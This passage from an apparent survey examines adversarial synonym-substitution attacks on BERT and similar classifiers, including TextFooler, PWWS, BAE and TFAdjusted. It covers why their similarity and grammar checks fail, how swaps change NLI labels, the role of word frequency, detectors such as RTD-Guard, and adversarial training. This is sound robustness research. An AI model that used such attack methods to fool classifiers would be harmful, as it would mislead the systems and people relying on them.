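Many of the remaining candidates are clearly wrong. In a headline about a "private team" planning a space flight, the vectors' candidates for "private" included "clandestine" and "soldier". BERT's candidates included "google" and "ukrainian" when the word was masked. When it was left visible, they included "independent", which fits, but also the opposite, "public".

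### Why word similarity misses wrong senses

A minimum word similarity works only if good substitutes tend to be closer to the original word than bad ones. Chiang and Lee tested whether the cosine similarity of counter-fitted vectors could separate sense-matched synonyms from one type of bad substitute at a time.

Chiang and Lee measured the check's performance by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of accepted substitutes that are right, and recall is the share of right substitutes that the check accepts. Suppose that at one threshold the check accepts 40 of 50 right substitutes and 30 of 50 wrong ones. Its recall is 40/50, or 80%, and its precision is 40/70, or 57%. Each threshold gives one point on the curve, and the area under the curve summarises all the points. A perfect check has an area of 1, and they give 0.5 as the value for random guessing.

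| Bad substitutes to separate from sense-matched synonyms | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Synonyms of another sense | 0.627 |
| Other forms of the same word | 0.433 |
| Antonyms | 0.980 |
| Random common words | 0.900 |
| Random rare words | 0.919 |

The check removes antonyms and unrelated words well, as expected from counter-fitted vectors. It is much worse at detecting substitutes that match the wrong sense of a word, because each word has a single vector. For example, "recommend" is as close to "urge" in a film review as in a travel warning.

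The figure of 0.433 for other forms of the same word is worse than guessing, because these forms are often closer to the original word than its real synonyms are. Raising the similarity threshold therefore favours them. This explains much of the behaviour of TFAdjusted, which requires a word similarity of at least 0.9. Other forms of the original word made up 43.2% of its swaps, compared with 5.0% of TextFooler's. In one news item, "recall vote" became "recall voted" and "world oil market" became "world oil marketed".

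Swaps that break the grammar barely change what a news story is about, so a classifier that assigns the story a different topic because of them has still made a mistake. These swaps are weak evidence about synonyms, but better evidence that small grammatical errors can mislead the model.

### Why sentence encoders miss antonyms

To test the sentence-similarity check, Chiang and Lee took the original news items and replaced one to ten of the words that TextFooler had changed. Each version contained only one type of substitute, such as antonyms or sense-matched synonyms. They then used the Universal Sentence Encoder to compare a 15-word window around the latest swap with the same part of the original.

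Replacing more words lowered the average similarity, but by almost the same amount for antonyms as for synonyms. Synonyms for the right and wrong senses of a word also scored nearly the same. Even random common words usually left the average above 0.80, while many attacks use a similarity threshold of around 0.85 or lower. The scores for individual sentences overlapped so much that no single threshold could separate good swaps from bad ones.

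The similarity is probably high because the two texts share almost all their words. Chiang and Lee point out that most sentence encoders are not trained to tell such pairs apart. Comparing whole sentences instead of windows raised the similarity further because the unchanged words then had more weight.

A different encoder can help with antonyms. Two small encoders trained on human ratings of sentence similarity, including the one A2T uses, separated antonyms from synonyms better on average. But A2T's encoder still couldn't distinguish the right sense of a word from the wrong one very well, and two of the strongest general-purpose encoders of the time did not solve the problem either.

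### Why the grammar checker misses wrong verb forms

TFAdjusted checks grammar with LanguageTool, an open-source program. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news items in which LanguageTool had found no errors and put the verbs into the wrong form. For instance, they changed "hire" to "hires" after "to", and "won" to "winning" where the sentence needed a past tense.

They altered an average of 4.37 verbs per item, but LanguageTool reported only 0.97 errors. It flagged no error in "IBM to hires even more new workers". TFAdjusted's two main safeguards therefore work badly together, because its high similarity threshold favours changes of word form and its grammar checker misses many of them.

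### How far WordNet can settle the question

For Chiang and Lee, a valid substitute must at least be a WordNet synonym of the original word. This is too strict for some swaps. In the space flight headline, where a team "sets" a launch date, BERT's candidates included "announces". A dictionary would not normally list that as a synonym of "sets", but it fits the sentence and barely changes its meaning. WordNet also contains little specialist vocabulary.

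Human ratings show a similar pattern. Crowdworkers in Hauser and colleagues' study accepted 24% of TextFooler's swaps in context, while only 9% of its swaps in the audit were other forms of the original word or WordNet synonyms for any of its senses. The samples differ, but many of the accepted swaps must have been outside WordNet's lists. People accepted 13% of PWWS's swaps, slightly below the sense-matched share. As Chiang and Lee acknowledge, a listed synonym can still sound wrong beside the other words in the sentence.

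Research on lexical substitution, the task of finding replacements that suit a sentence, gives more reason for caution. *Swords* (2021) describes a test collection for this task. In earlier collections, people had listed substitutes from memory and missed many suitable words, so the *Swords* annotators judged a large pool of candidates instead. A word counts as acceptable if more than half of them would consider using it. This standard is closer to what an attack needs than membership in a synonym set.

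Respondents in a later survey also preferred words outside the standard lists. Vladika, Meisenbacher and Matthes (2025), in *Lexical Substitution is not Synonym Substitution*, asked 21 colleagues to choose replacements for words in 60 sentences. When the original word was visible and the options were single words, 62% of responses went to a word from their RoBERTa-based method and 25% to the best word from human annotators. They say the method filters out WordNet's synonyms. However, the respondents chose the most suitable replacement, which may not be the one closest in meaning. Vladika and colleagues also found that without the filter, the method sometimes proposed antonyms.

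The main audit covers only news topics, where a change of meaning often doesn't change the correct label. Vladika and colleagues replaced words throughout AG News and trained a recurrent network on the result. The network reached 83.0% accuracy, compared with 88.4% for the original text, so most of the information about the topic remained. For example, TextFooler changed "arthritis patients in Singapore" to "bursitis patients in Malaysia", which makes the story false but keeps it about the same kind of subject.

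Sense-matched synonyms were also rare outside news, making up only 0.9% of TextFooler's swaps on the short film-review phrases of SST-2 and 1.4% on IMDB. The many names in news, which have no real synonyms, therefore do not explain the low figures.

Chiang and Lee's counts support the conclusion that these attacks rarely use dictionary synonyms, but not their broader conclusion that the attacks are unsuitable for measuring a model's vulnerability. They did not measure how often an attack limited to sense-matched synonyms would succeed, so they leave open whether BERT would withstand one.

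### When a substitution changes the correct label in NLI

NLI needs a different test, because the correct label depends on how the hypothesis relates to the premise. For example, the premise "A kid in a red hat is running" entails the hypothesis "A kid is running". The table shows the correct label after replacing "kid" in only one of these sentences.

| Substitute for "kid" | Replaced in the hypothesis | Replaced in the premise |
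|---|---|---|
| "child" (synonym) | entailment | entailment |
| "girl" (narrower term) | neutral | entailment |
| "person" (broader term) | entailment | neutral |

Replacing "kid" with "girl" in the hypothesis makes the label neutral, because a kid who is running may not be a girl. The same swap in the premise is harmless, because every girl is a kid. A broader term is harmless in the hypothesis but makes the label neutral in the premise.

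The pattern differs for pairs that start with another label. The next table applies when both sentences describe the same scene and the word is not in a negative statement.

| Correct label before the swap | Narrower term in hypothesis | Broader term in hypothesis | Narrower term in premise | Broader term in premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | may change | stays | stays | may become neutral |
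| Contradiction | stays | may change | stays | may become neutral |
| Neutral | may become contradiction | may become entailment | may change | stays |

The premise "The pet is a cat" contradicts the hypothesis "The pet is a dog". Replacing "dog" with "poodle" keeps the contradiction, since every poodle is a dog, but replacing it with "animal" changes the correct label to entailment. A true synonym in the right sense leaves the label unchanged wherever it appears.

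*NatLogAttack* (Zheng and Zhu, 2023) attacks NLI models using rules of this kind. The rules come from natural logic, a system for working out how replacing a word affects what follows from a sentence. Zheng and Zhu treat a neutral pair as still neutral after the hypothesis is made narrower, but there are exceptions. For example, the premise "The man owns no dogs" is neutral towards "The man owns a pet" but contradicts the narrower "The man owns a dog".

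Negation reverses the effect of broader and narrower terms on entailment. *Decomposing Natural Logic Inferences in Neural NLI* (2021) gives the premise "I did not eat any fruit for breakfast", which entails that the speaker did not eat any raspberries. Swapping "fruit" and "raspberries" would make the label neutral. The word "all" has the same effect on the noun after it, but not on the verb. "All the kids run" therefore entails "All the boys run", while "All the kids sprint" would be neutral.

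*Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation* (2020) introduces a dataset for testing whether models follow the rules of lexical entailment and negation. Each example replaces one noun with a broader or narrower term from WordNet, such as "flowers" with "plants". Each pair of sentences appears in both orders, once labeled entailment and once labeled neutral.

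Cosine similarity cannot enforce these rules because it is symmetric. "Kid" is as similar to "girl" as "girl" is to "kid", although only one of the two swaps is safe in a given position. Comparing the old and new hypotheses with a sentence encoder also leaves out the premise. Jin and colleagues add that their encoder was less sensitive to changes of meaning in the short sentences of NLI datasets.

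Some swaps in natural language inference (NLI) do appear to leave the correct label unchanged. For a premise about a child with wet hair and a beach ball, TextFooler changed "The child is at the beach" to "The youngster is at the shore", and BERT's predicted label changed. The premise does not establish either statement, so the correct label is neutral for both.

To find out how common such cases are, Zheng and Zhu asked at least three crowdworkers to label each altered pair and took the majority answer. They counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the model and the workers' label matched the intended one. On SNLI with BERT, the success rates were 34.5% for TextFooler, 31.6% for BERT-Attack and 29.9% for PWWS. Yoo and Qi had reported rates of 97.5% for TextFooler and 98.5% for PWWS without a human check. The experiments used different copies of BERT, and Zheng and Zhu's attacks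 could also change the premise, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many attacks counted as successful without a human check change the correct label.

The result is much less favourable to TextFooler than the 85% label agreement that Jin and colleagues found on SNLI. Both figures are open to doubt, because Jin and colleagues used a very small panel and crowdworkers often disagree about NLI labels even for unaltered text. Zheng and Zhu's own attack, which follows the rules of natural logic, reached only 35.7% on SNLI. Even so, errors that the workers confirmed on about a third of pairs are a serious weakness.

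Zheng and Zhu also made changes that should alter the label and counted a success if the model gave the wrong answer. In one example, they changed "women" to "matriarchs" in a hypothesis about two bald women. The hypothesis no longer followed from the premise, but RoBERTa still predicted entailment. Changes from entailment to neutral, which could also include inserted words, caused confirmed errors by RoBERTa at a rate of 56.8% on SNLI, with an average of 2.6 queries. An ordinary substitution attack would miss these errors because it treats the original label as still correct and counts only a changed prediction as a success.

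## Measurements of what the successful swaps have in common

Most of the substitutes that fool BERT are not dictionary synonyms, but this alone does not explain why the label changes, because people still recognise the original sentiment in most of TextFooler's texts. Researchers have looked for causes in the rarity of the substitutes, the classifier's reliance on a few telling words, and where the altered texts lie among the model's internal vectors. They can measure all three, but a property shared by successful swaps may be a by-product of how the attack found them.

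### Rare words and rare word pairs

A classifier learns how to treat a word from the training texts that contain it, so it may handle rare words badly. Lu and colleagues, whose 2023 study appeared in revised form in 2024, tested this idea by counting n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. Let φ(g) be the number of times that the n-gram g occurs in the training set. A text x with L words contains L − n + 1 n-grams, and its n-gram frequency is their average count:

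Φₙ(x) = [φ(g₁) + φ(g₂) + … + φ(g_{L−n+1})] / (L − n + 1).

The experiments covered six attacks on 1,000 test texts from IMDB and AG News: the genetic attack, PWWS, TextFooler, particle swarm, local search, and HotFlip, which uses gradients. The victim models were BERT, a convolutional network and a recurrent network. The table compares the n-gram frequency of the successfully altered texts with that of the originals, averaged over all attacks, models and datasets.

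| Length of run | Lower | Unchanged | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single words | 91.3% | 0.8% | 8.0% |
| Two words | 93.5% | 2.6% | 3.9% |
| Three words | 87.3% | 10.6% | 2.2% |
| Four words | 72.6% | 26.2% | 1.2% |

Nearly all the unchanged cases arise because neither the old run nor the new one occurs in the training set.

One example shows why word pairs are more informative than single words. A reviewer doubts that "even very small children will be impressed by this tired retread", and the attack replaces "impressed" with "stunning". The new word is more common in the training set, with 22 occurrences against 6, so the average single-word frequency of the 16-word sentence rises by (22 − 6)/16 = 1. But "be impressed" and "impressed by" occur five times in total, while "be stunning" and "stunning by" never occur, so the average frequency of the sentence's 15 word pairs falls by 5/15, or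 about 0.33. The swap also breaks the grammar, and that kind of error often shows up in word-pair counts.

These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how often an arbitrary swap would lower the frequency. Most word pairs in the original, human-written texts are common, so changing one word will usually produce a rarer pair. The average also gives great weight to very common words, so one swap from a word that occurs 10,000 times to one that occurs 50 times outweighs many swaps in the other direction. Finally, none of the six attacks takes its candidates from a masked language model, which tends to propose common words.

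### Whether rarity causes the errors

An earlier paper, *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues, 2020), provides the missing comparison with arbitrary swaps. It reports four attacks on RoBERTa: the genetic attack, PWWS, and two that replaced randomly chosen words with WordNet synonyms. One of these two picked a synonym at random, and the other picked the one that most reduced the model's confidence. Without an attack, RoBERTa's accuracy was 93.4% on IMDB and 94.9% on SST-2. The word counts below are typical values, converted from the average logarithms in the paper.

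| Choice of swaps | IMDB: count of original word | IMDB: count of substitute | IMDB: accuracy after | SST-2: count of original word | SST-2: count of substitute | SST-2: accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word, random synonym | 2,000 | 30 | 87.3% | 220 | 8 | 87.2% |
| Random word, most damaging synonym | 2,000 | 37 | 41.5% | 220 | 8 | 68.9% |
| Genetic attack | 670 | 40 | 47.7% | 80 | 7 | 40.8% |
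| PWWS | 990 | 80 | 41.0% | 120 | 18 | 57.4% |

Random swaps introduced the rarest words on IMDB, yet they lowered accuracy by only six points. On average they replaced a word with one about 67 times rarer, compared with about 12 times rarer for PWWS, which cut accuracy by more than half. The methods in the first two rows both choose the words to replace at random and draw on the same lists of synonyms, and their substitutes are almost equally rare. Choosing the synonym by its effect on the model lowers accuracy by a further 46 points on IMDB and 18 on SST-2, and rarity cannot explain that difference.

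Rarity alone is therefore not enough to fool RoBERTa, though it may help. Lu and colleagues randomly substituted words in each IMDB test review to make one version with a lower n-gram frequency and one with a higher. A convolutional network was about as confident in the correct label for the higher-frequency versions as for the originals, but less confident for the lower-frequency ones. This suggests that rarity does some harm even without a search for the most damaging swap. But the substitutes may also differ in quality, because a common synonym is more likely to suit the sentence than an obscure one.

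Rare substitutes are often poor ones too. Chiang and Lee's list of substitutes for "on" generated with counter-fitted vectors includes the French "sur", the Spanish "sobre", and "Orn". All three are presumably rare in English news and wrong in any English sentence. A classifier may fail on such words because they were rare in its training data or because the text no longer makes sense. Hauser and colleagues favour the second explanation and attribute most of the success of these attacks to poor input.

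A cleaner test would allow only substitutes as common as the original words. Mozes and colleagues tried this in preliminary experiments and found that the attacks became much weaker. But the restriction also left fewer candidates, which would weaken the attacks however common the words were. A more informative experiment would compare equally long lists of common and rare substitutes that people had rated as equally good.

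### Training on low-frequency substitutions

If rare word combinations cause the errors, training on them should make a classifier more robust. Lu and colleagues tested this with a training method that represents each word as a weighted average of its own vector and the vectors of its substitutes. The vector for "hard" might become 50% "hard", 30% "challenging" and 20% "difficult". The usual version uses gradients to shift the weights towards the mixture that most increases the model's error. The new version instead shifts them towards substitutes that make the text's words or word pairs rarer, which doesn't require identifying the substitutes that currently mislead the model.

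The table gives BERT's accuracy before and after attack.

| Dataset | Weights guided by | Clean | PWWS | TextFooler | Local search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | no special training | 94.1% | 34.7% | 36.2% | 3.5% |
| IMDB | gradients | 92.9% | 63.4% | 65.0% | 58.5% |
| IMDB | word frequency | 93.2% | 66.1% | 67.3% | 63.3% |
| IMDB | pair frequency | 93.3% | 67.0% | 67.5% | 64.4% |
| AG News | no special training | 94.7% | 71.8% | 70.1% | 50.2% |
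| AG News | gradients | 94.5% | 86.7% | 85.9% | 83.5% |
| AG News | word frequency | 94.0% | 85.5% | 84.2% | 81.0% |
| AG News | pair frequency | 94.5% | 86.0% | 84.4% | 83.6% |

Averaged over the three kinds of model, accuracy under attack on IMDB was 69.3% with pair frequency and 68.2% with gradients. On AG News, it was 85.5% with pair frequency and 86.1% with gradients. Frequency counts are therefore about as good as gradients for finding useful training examples, and pair counts are slightly better than word counts.

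Something simpler than rarity could also explain this result. The program updates its frequency counts during training, so substitutes it uses often stop counting as rare, and the weights shift to others. Over time the model trains on most of the permitted substitutes, including the bad ones. That would help against attacks that use the same substitution sets, whatever originally caused the errors. The main comparison doesn't include a version in which the weights move in random directions, so it doesn't show how much the frequency information adds.

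A smaller experiment on AG News partly fills this gap. Lu and colleagues added lower-frequency versions of the training texts to the training set, measuring frequency over runs of one to four words, and attacked the resulting models with PWWS. Word pairs gave the best protection, and longer runs gave less. They explain that almost any swap makes a four-word run rarer, so choosing swaps by four-word frequency is close to choosing at random. The decline suggests that frequency carries some useful information, at least for pairs.

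### Words that predict the label

A second explanation concerns the words that an attack removes, rather than the frequency of the words it inserts. Fine-tuning minimises a loss, usually −log p, where p is the model's probability for the correct label. The loss does not depend on how the model arrives at p, so the model can reduce it by relying on any word that helps to predict the label in the training set, whether or not that word is the reason for the label.

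Words strongly linked to a label also reduce what the model learns from other words. In training, each text pushes up the raw score of its correct label in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that label. With two labels and an untrained model, p is about 0.5, so 1 − p is also about 0.5. Once the model has learned that "superb" goes with positive reviews, it may give a positive review containing the word a p of 0.98, which reduces 1 − p to 0.02. The model then learns very little from that review about "moving" or "well paced", although a human reader would count them as further evidence. If an attack later replaces "superb" with a word the model has learned little about, the remaining words may not be enough to keep the prediction positive.

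This account fits the finding that TextFooler did far less damage when it replaced randomly chosen words. It is sensible for a classifier to rely on "superb", because readers do too. It is more troubling when a classifier relies on a word that predicts the label only because of how people made the dataset. The best evidence of this comes from natural language inference (NLI).

To build SNLI and MultiNLI, crowdworkers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premise, a hypothesis has nothing to follow from or contradict, so on a fair dataset the classifier should do little better than guessing. It reached 67.0% accuracy on SNLI and about 53% on MultiNLI, whereas always choosing the most common label gives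 34.3% and about 35%, respectively.

The clues come from the workers' shortcuts. To contradict a caption, many workers added a negation or wrote that someone was sleeping. To write something that must be true, they replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "guitar" with "instrument". To write something that might be true, they added an adjective or a purpose. Gururangan and colleagues ranked such clues by pointwise mutual information,

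PMI(word, label) = log [p(word, label) / (p(word) · p(label))],

which is high if the word occurs with the label more often than chance would predict. "Nobody", "no" and "sleeping" rank high for contradiction, and "outdoors", "instrument" and "animal" for entailment. No single word explains much, since none of the five strongest cues for contradiction in SNLI occurs in more than 3.2% of the contradicting hypotheses.

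Models that read both sentences did much better where the clues were present. ESIM, one of the older NLI models, was right on 92.6% of the SNLI pairs that the hypothesis-only classifier had labelled correctly and on 71.3% of the rest. For MultiNLI pairs from the same sources as the training data, the figures were 86.2% and 59.3%. Part of the gap may be because the pairs with clues are also easier to reason about. Gururangan and colleagues note that a pair with a clue is still a valid example, since "animal" really is a more general word for "dog".

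Newer tests still find these clues. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), a fine-tuned BERT classifier given only the hypothesis reached 72% on SNLI, compared with 64% for a simple word-counting method. The study also found clues in NLI data written by large language models. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), the strongest clues for contradiction are "not", "nobody", "no" and "never", and a hypothesis-only model's average confidence was 84% when they occurred. The clues for the other labels are weaker and less consistent. For example, "outside" was associated with neutral in that study but with entailment in the 2018 study.

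A synonym swap that preserves the meaning of the hypothesis could therefore still remove a cue or add a misleading one. If the model treats "instrument" as partial evidence of entailment, replacing it with any other word weakens that evidence. None of the studies described here has counted how often successful attacks on NLI models replace such cue words, so the link remains an inference.

Reliance on the hypothesis cannot be the whole explanation, because TextFooler and BERT-Attack each fooled BERT on most SNLI pairs by altering only the premise. A model that ignored the premise would have kept the same label, so BERT clearly uses the premise, though not reliably.

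### NLI pairs that differ by one word

Another test measures a model's knowledge of individual words without searching for damaging swaps. In *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018) took premises from the SNLI training set and made each hypothesis by replacing one word of the premise with another that also occurs in the training set. Three crowdworkers checked each pair, leaving 8,193 pairs. Estimated human accuracy was 94.1%.

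Three pre-BERT models scored between 84.7% and 87.9% on the ordinary SNLI test but only 51.9% to 65.6% on the new pairs. Their errors varied greatly with the kind of replacement.

| Replacement | Correct label | Pairs | Decomposable Attention | ESIM | Residual encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms ("happy", "joyful") | entailment | 894 | 97.5% | 99.7% | 86.1% |
| Colours ("red", "blue") | contradiction | 699 | 85.0% | 96.1% | 87.0% |
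| Antonyms ("loves", "dislikes") | contradiction | 1,147 | 41.6% | 70.4% | 58.2% |
| Countries ("Mexico", "Peru") | contradiction | 613 | 15.2% | 25.4% | 66.2% |
| Ordinals ("fifth", "16th") | contradiction | 663 | 2.1% | 21.0% | 5.4% |

The models made very few errors on synonyms. They mostly failed by predicting entailment when the meaning had changed, which is the opposite of the error a synonym attack is meant to cause. However, their accuracy on synonyms may not come from having learned which words are synonyms. Glockner and colleagues suspect that the models predict entailment whenever two sentences share nearly all their words, which would make them right on every synonym pair and wrong on every contradiction.

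The test also gives the frequency explanation some support in NLI, which the frequency studies did not cover. ESIM's accuracy depended heavily on how often the two words of a pair had appeared in contradictory training examples, one in the premise and the other in the hypothesis. Accuracy was 40.2% with no such examples, 70.6% with one to four, and 98.5% with a hundred or more. ESIM seems to have learned these relations one pair at a time. If BERT did the same during fine-tuning, it would learn little about a pair such as "runner" and "racer", although its pre-training should provide some knowledge of both words.

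### Where altered texts lie inside the model

A third explanation is that the model's representations of synonyms are too far apart, so a swap that seems small to a reader changes the representation a lot. The most direct test would measure the distance between synonyms in context, first in pre-trained BERT and then after fine-tuning. None of the studies described here did this. Forgetting during fine-tuning might drive synonyms apart, but the evidence on forgetting comes from experiments that change the training, not from measured distances between synonyms.

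The most relevant measurement is of the word vectors at the model's input. *SemRoDe* (2024), a paper on training for robustness, describes a word swap as adding a large shift to the word's vector, with a size that depends on the pair of words. Training methods that add disturbances to word vectors normally limit them to a size of 0.5, which is small by comparison. This may explain why protection against small disturbances does not carry over to synonym swaps. It does not show that synonyms lie further apart than the task requires, because that would require a comparison with unrelated words.

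In older models, the opposite problem, confusing words because their vectors are too close, is better documented. Glockner and colleagues grouped contradictory word pairs by the cosine similarity of their vectors. The Decomposable Attention model, which keeps its word vectors fixed during training, was right on 46.2% of pairs with a similarity between 0.5 and 0.6, but on only 20.2% of those above 0.9.

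There is also no direct measurement of how splitting rare words into pieces affects these attacks. A direct test would compare substitutes that BERT keeps whole with equally good substitutes that it splits. BERT-Attack did nearly as much damage when it skipped all words with several pieces, so an attack can succeed without splitting.

More evidence exists on the position of whole texts. Dong and colleagues stated in 2021 that adversarial texts generally lie outside the data used for pre-training, but cited earlier work for this instead of measuring it. A year later, Nguyen and Luu (2022), in *Textual Manifold-based Defense Against Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, tested a related claim about the texts of the task itself. They used the vector from which the final layer predicts the label. A second network, the generator, learned to produce vectors like those of natural reviews. For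 a text with vector t, they found the closest vector t̂ among a sample of the generator's outputs and measured

d(t) = ‖t − t̂‖₂.

A large distance means that the text's vector is unlike those of ordinary reviews. The comparison covered IMDB test reviews and two altered versions of each, one from BERT-Attack and one in which random synonyms replaced the same average share of words. In the plots, the distances for the BERT-Attack versions are clearly larger than those for the originals, while the distances for the random-synonym versions are almost the same as for the originals. The pattern holds for BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet.

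Ordinary synonym swaps therefore do not move a review far from the usual data, but successful attacks do. The unusual position may not cause the error, however. The attack keeps only swaps that change the label, and the label depends on this vector, so the vector must have moved towards the other class. BERT-Attack also stops as soon as the label changes, which will tend to leave the text near the boundary between the classes, where few natural reviews lie. Nguyen and Luu did not include a useful control, unaltered reviews on which the model's confidence is equally low.

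They also built a defence that replaces t with t̂ before the final layer. On IMDB, it raised BERT's accuracy from 2.3% to 44.2% under TextFooler and from 1.0% to 33.7% under BERT-Attack, with no loss of clean accuracy. More than half of the reviews were still misclassified under both attacks, so returning the vector to the usual region recovers only part of the lost accuracy.

The defence succeeded with a generator that produces separate clusters of vectors. With a generator that can also produce vectors between the clusters, accuracy under BERT-Attack was only 4.3%, even though this generator fitted the reviews only slightly worse. This fits the idea that attacked texts lie in the gap between the classes, where the second generator can leave them. Randomness may also contribute to the defence's success, since it samples candidates for t̂. *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial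 Example Detection* (2023) cites experiments in which random changes to the input undid many adversarial texts.

### Detecting the substituted words

Detectors use the same properties to recognise attacked texts. Whether their success rates show that the texts look unnatural, as people often assume, depends on what each detector measures.

The method of Mozes and colleagues relies on word frequency:

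1. Find every word whose count in the training set is below a threshold.
2. Replace it with the most frequent of its WordNet synonyms and its neighbours among the GloVe vectors, if that word is more common.
3. Flag the text if the probability of the predicted label falls by more than a set amount.

In one example, PWWS changed "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" to "a impertinent odoriferous and playful romantic comedy", and RoBERTa's prediction changed from positive (99.9%) to negative (56.3%). The detector replaced the two substitutes with "smart" and "sweet", which restored the original prediction. "Impertinent" and "odoriferous" are both rare, and both are synonyms for the wrong sense of the word they replaced, so the two faults occur together here too.

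On IMDB, the method flagged 76.4% of the successful PWWS examples and 81.5% of those from the genetic attack, but it also wrongly flagged 9.3% of the unaltered reviews. It caught fewer on the short phrases of SST-2, flagging 65.6% for PWWS and 57.0% for the genetic attack. Replacing the rare words also restored much of the accuracy lost to the attacks. For PWWS on IMDB, accuracy rose from 41.0% to 75.4%.

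RTD-Guard, a detector that Zhu and colleagues described in March 2026, masks the pieces of a text that look most out of place and checks whether the victim model's confidence shifts. It finds these pieces with ELECTRA, a network whose pre-training resembles an attack. One part of ELECTRA fills masked positions with plausible words, and the other learns to identify the replacements. RTD-Guard uses the second part without further training. Its score is the squared change in the probability of the predicted label, and the default threshold of 0.09 corresponds to a change of 0.3.

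BERT assigned the wrong label, world news, to the news item containing "hoax battalion leiter", with a probability of 0.54. After masking, the correct label had a probability of 0.96, so world news had at most 0.04. The probability of world news therefore fell by at least 0.50, and the score is at least 0.25, well above the threshold.

Zhu and colleagues compared several detectors on the same attacks against BERT. The next table shows the share of successful attacks on AG News that each detector caught while wrongly flagging 10% of unaltered texts. The perplexity method uses GPT-2, an older language model, to score how improbable the text is. GradMask uses the victim model's gradients to find important words and masks only one or two of them.

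| Attack | Perplexity | Word frequency | GradMask | RTD-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 69.5% | 82.4% | 95.4% | 97.5% |
| PWWS | 66.2% | 91.0% | 90.9% | 98.1% |
| BAE | 23.0% | 65.0% | 90.6% | 98.1% |
| TFAdjusted | 31.4% | 64.1% | 99.0% | 100% |

The frequency method does much worse on BAE, whose candidates come from a masked language model. On IMDB, for example, it caught 62.1% of BAE's examples but 88.2% of those from PWWS. BAE evidently fools BERT in many cases with words that aren't rare enough for the method to detect, which is further evidence that rarity is only part of the explanation.

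Perplexity comes closest to measuring how natural a text looks, and by that measure the attacks vary widely. A detector that guessed at random would catch 10% of altered texts at this setting. One that uses GPT-2 perplexity catches 23.0% of BAE's altered news items, so it misses most of them. It catches 69.5% of TextFooler's altered texts on AG News and 43.9% on IMDB. Perplexity averages over the whole text, so a few strange words may barely change the score of a long review even if a reader would notice them at once.

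GradMask catches more than 90% of the examples from every attack in the table without checking whether words look natural. The attacks stop as soon as the label changes, often with a low probability for the new label, and the change depends on a combination of swaps. Masking one or two important words can therefore be enough to undo the change, which is why GradMask works.

The same fragility helps RTD-Guard detect attacks. In a story about an Olympic cyclist, it masked some of the substitutes but left "won the gold decorating" and "routing bicycles" in place. BERT still returned to the correct label, sports, with a probability of 0.98. The high detection rates therefore show that the texts contain words that ELECTRA flags as out of place and that the label caused by the swaps is easy to reverse. They do not measure the share of swaps a reader would find unnatural.

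TFAdjusted's developers set its limits so that people would, on average, agree that the meaning survived. GPT-2 flagged fewer than a third of its news items as suspicious, but RTD-Guard caught every item at the 10% setting. That setting allows many false alarms. If 10 of every 10,000 incoming texts were attacks, RTD-Guard would catch nearly all of them but also flag about 1,000 ordinary texts, so only about one alarm in a hundred would be real.

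## Experiments that change the training

Changing how a classifier is trained tests a suspected cause better than attack runs or counts of successful swaps, which only describe an existing classifier. Researchers can train two copies of BERT that differ only in the suspected cause, run the same attack on both, and compare the results. If swaps fool BERT because fine-tuning made it forget useful features, preventing the forgetting should make it more robust. If the cause is instead that the substituted words were missing from the fine-tuning data, training on them should help more.

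These experiments are limited because a new training method usually changes several things at once and can protect a model without removing the original cause of the weakness. After-attack accuracy also counts a prediction as correct if it keeps the original label, even when a swap changed the meaning and the label should have changed too.

### Retraining on stored examples

The 2019 paper "Is BERT Really Robust?", which introduced TextFooler, tested the simplest method. TextFooler was run against BERT on training texts from MR and SNLI, and the altered texts that fooled the model were added to the training data with their original labels. BERT was then retrained and attacked again.

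| | MR, before | MR, retrained | SNLI, before | SNLI, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After-attack accuracy | 11.5% | 18.7% | 4.0% | 8.3% |
| Words changed | 16.7% | 21.0% | 18.5% | 20.1% |

The attack had to change slightly more words, but it still succeeded on most texts. A likely reason is that the stored examples target the old model's weaknesses, while TextFooler runs a new search for the new model's weaknesses.

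Later attempts at the same method had mixed results. In *Defending Pre-trained Language Models from Adversarial Word Substitution Without Performance Sacrifice*, Bao, Wang and Zhao (2021) raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 16.9% to 34.6% on MR and from 11.3% to 33.4% on MultiNLI. Hauser and colleagues reduced TextFooler's success rate on AG News from 85.0% to 56.2%, but on Yelp it rose from 90.5% to 95.1%, even though they had added 179,335 altered reviews to the training data. They suspect that Yelp reviews are so easy to attack that the model learned little from the added examples, many of which had only one or two swaps.

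### Searching for the worst swaps during training

Adversarial fine-tuning repeats the search as the model changes. Let θ stand for the model's weights, B(x) for the permitted versions of a text x, and L for the loss. The aim is

min over θ of the average, over all training pairs (x, y), of [ max over x̂ in B(x) of L(x, x̂, y) ].

The inner step looks for the version x̂ that currently does the most damage, and the outer step adjusts the weights to reduce that damage. In their 2021 paper on fine-tuning, Dong and colleagues used the loss

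L = −log q(y | x) + β · KL(q(· | x) ‖ q(· | x̂)),

where q gives the model's label probabilities. The first term is the usual penalty for a wrong or hesitant answer on the original text. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the probabilities for the altered text differ from those for the original, and is zero if they are the same.

The weight β was 10 for IMDB, so the loss heavily penalizes differences between the model's predictions for the original and altered reviews. For example, if the probability of the correct label is 0.90 for the original review and 0.60 for the altered one, the first term is 0.11 and the second is 10 × 0.23 = 2.3. Training will then change the model far more to make the two predictions agree than to raise the 0.90.

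The inner step is difficult. TextFooler needs about 1,100 queries for an average IMDB review, so attacking all 25,000 training reviews once would take about 28 million queries. Gradients would be much faster, but a gradient describes the effect of a small change, and "superb" can't be changed gradually into "wondrous".

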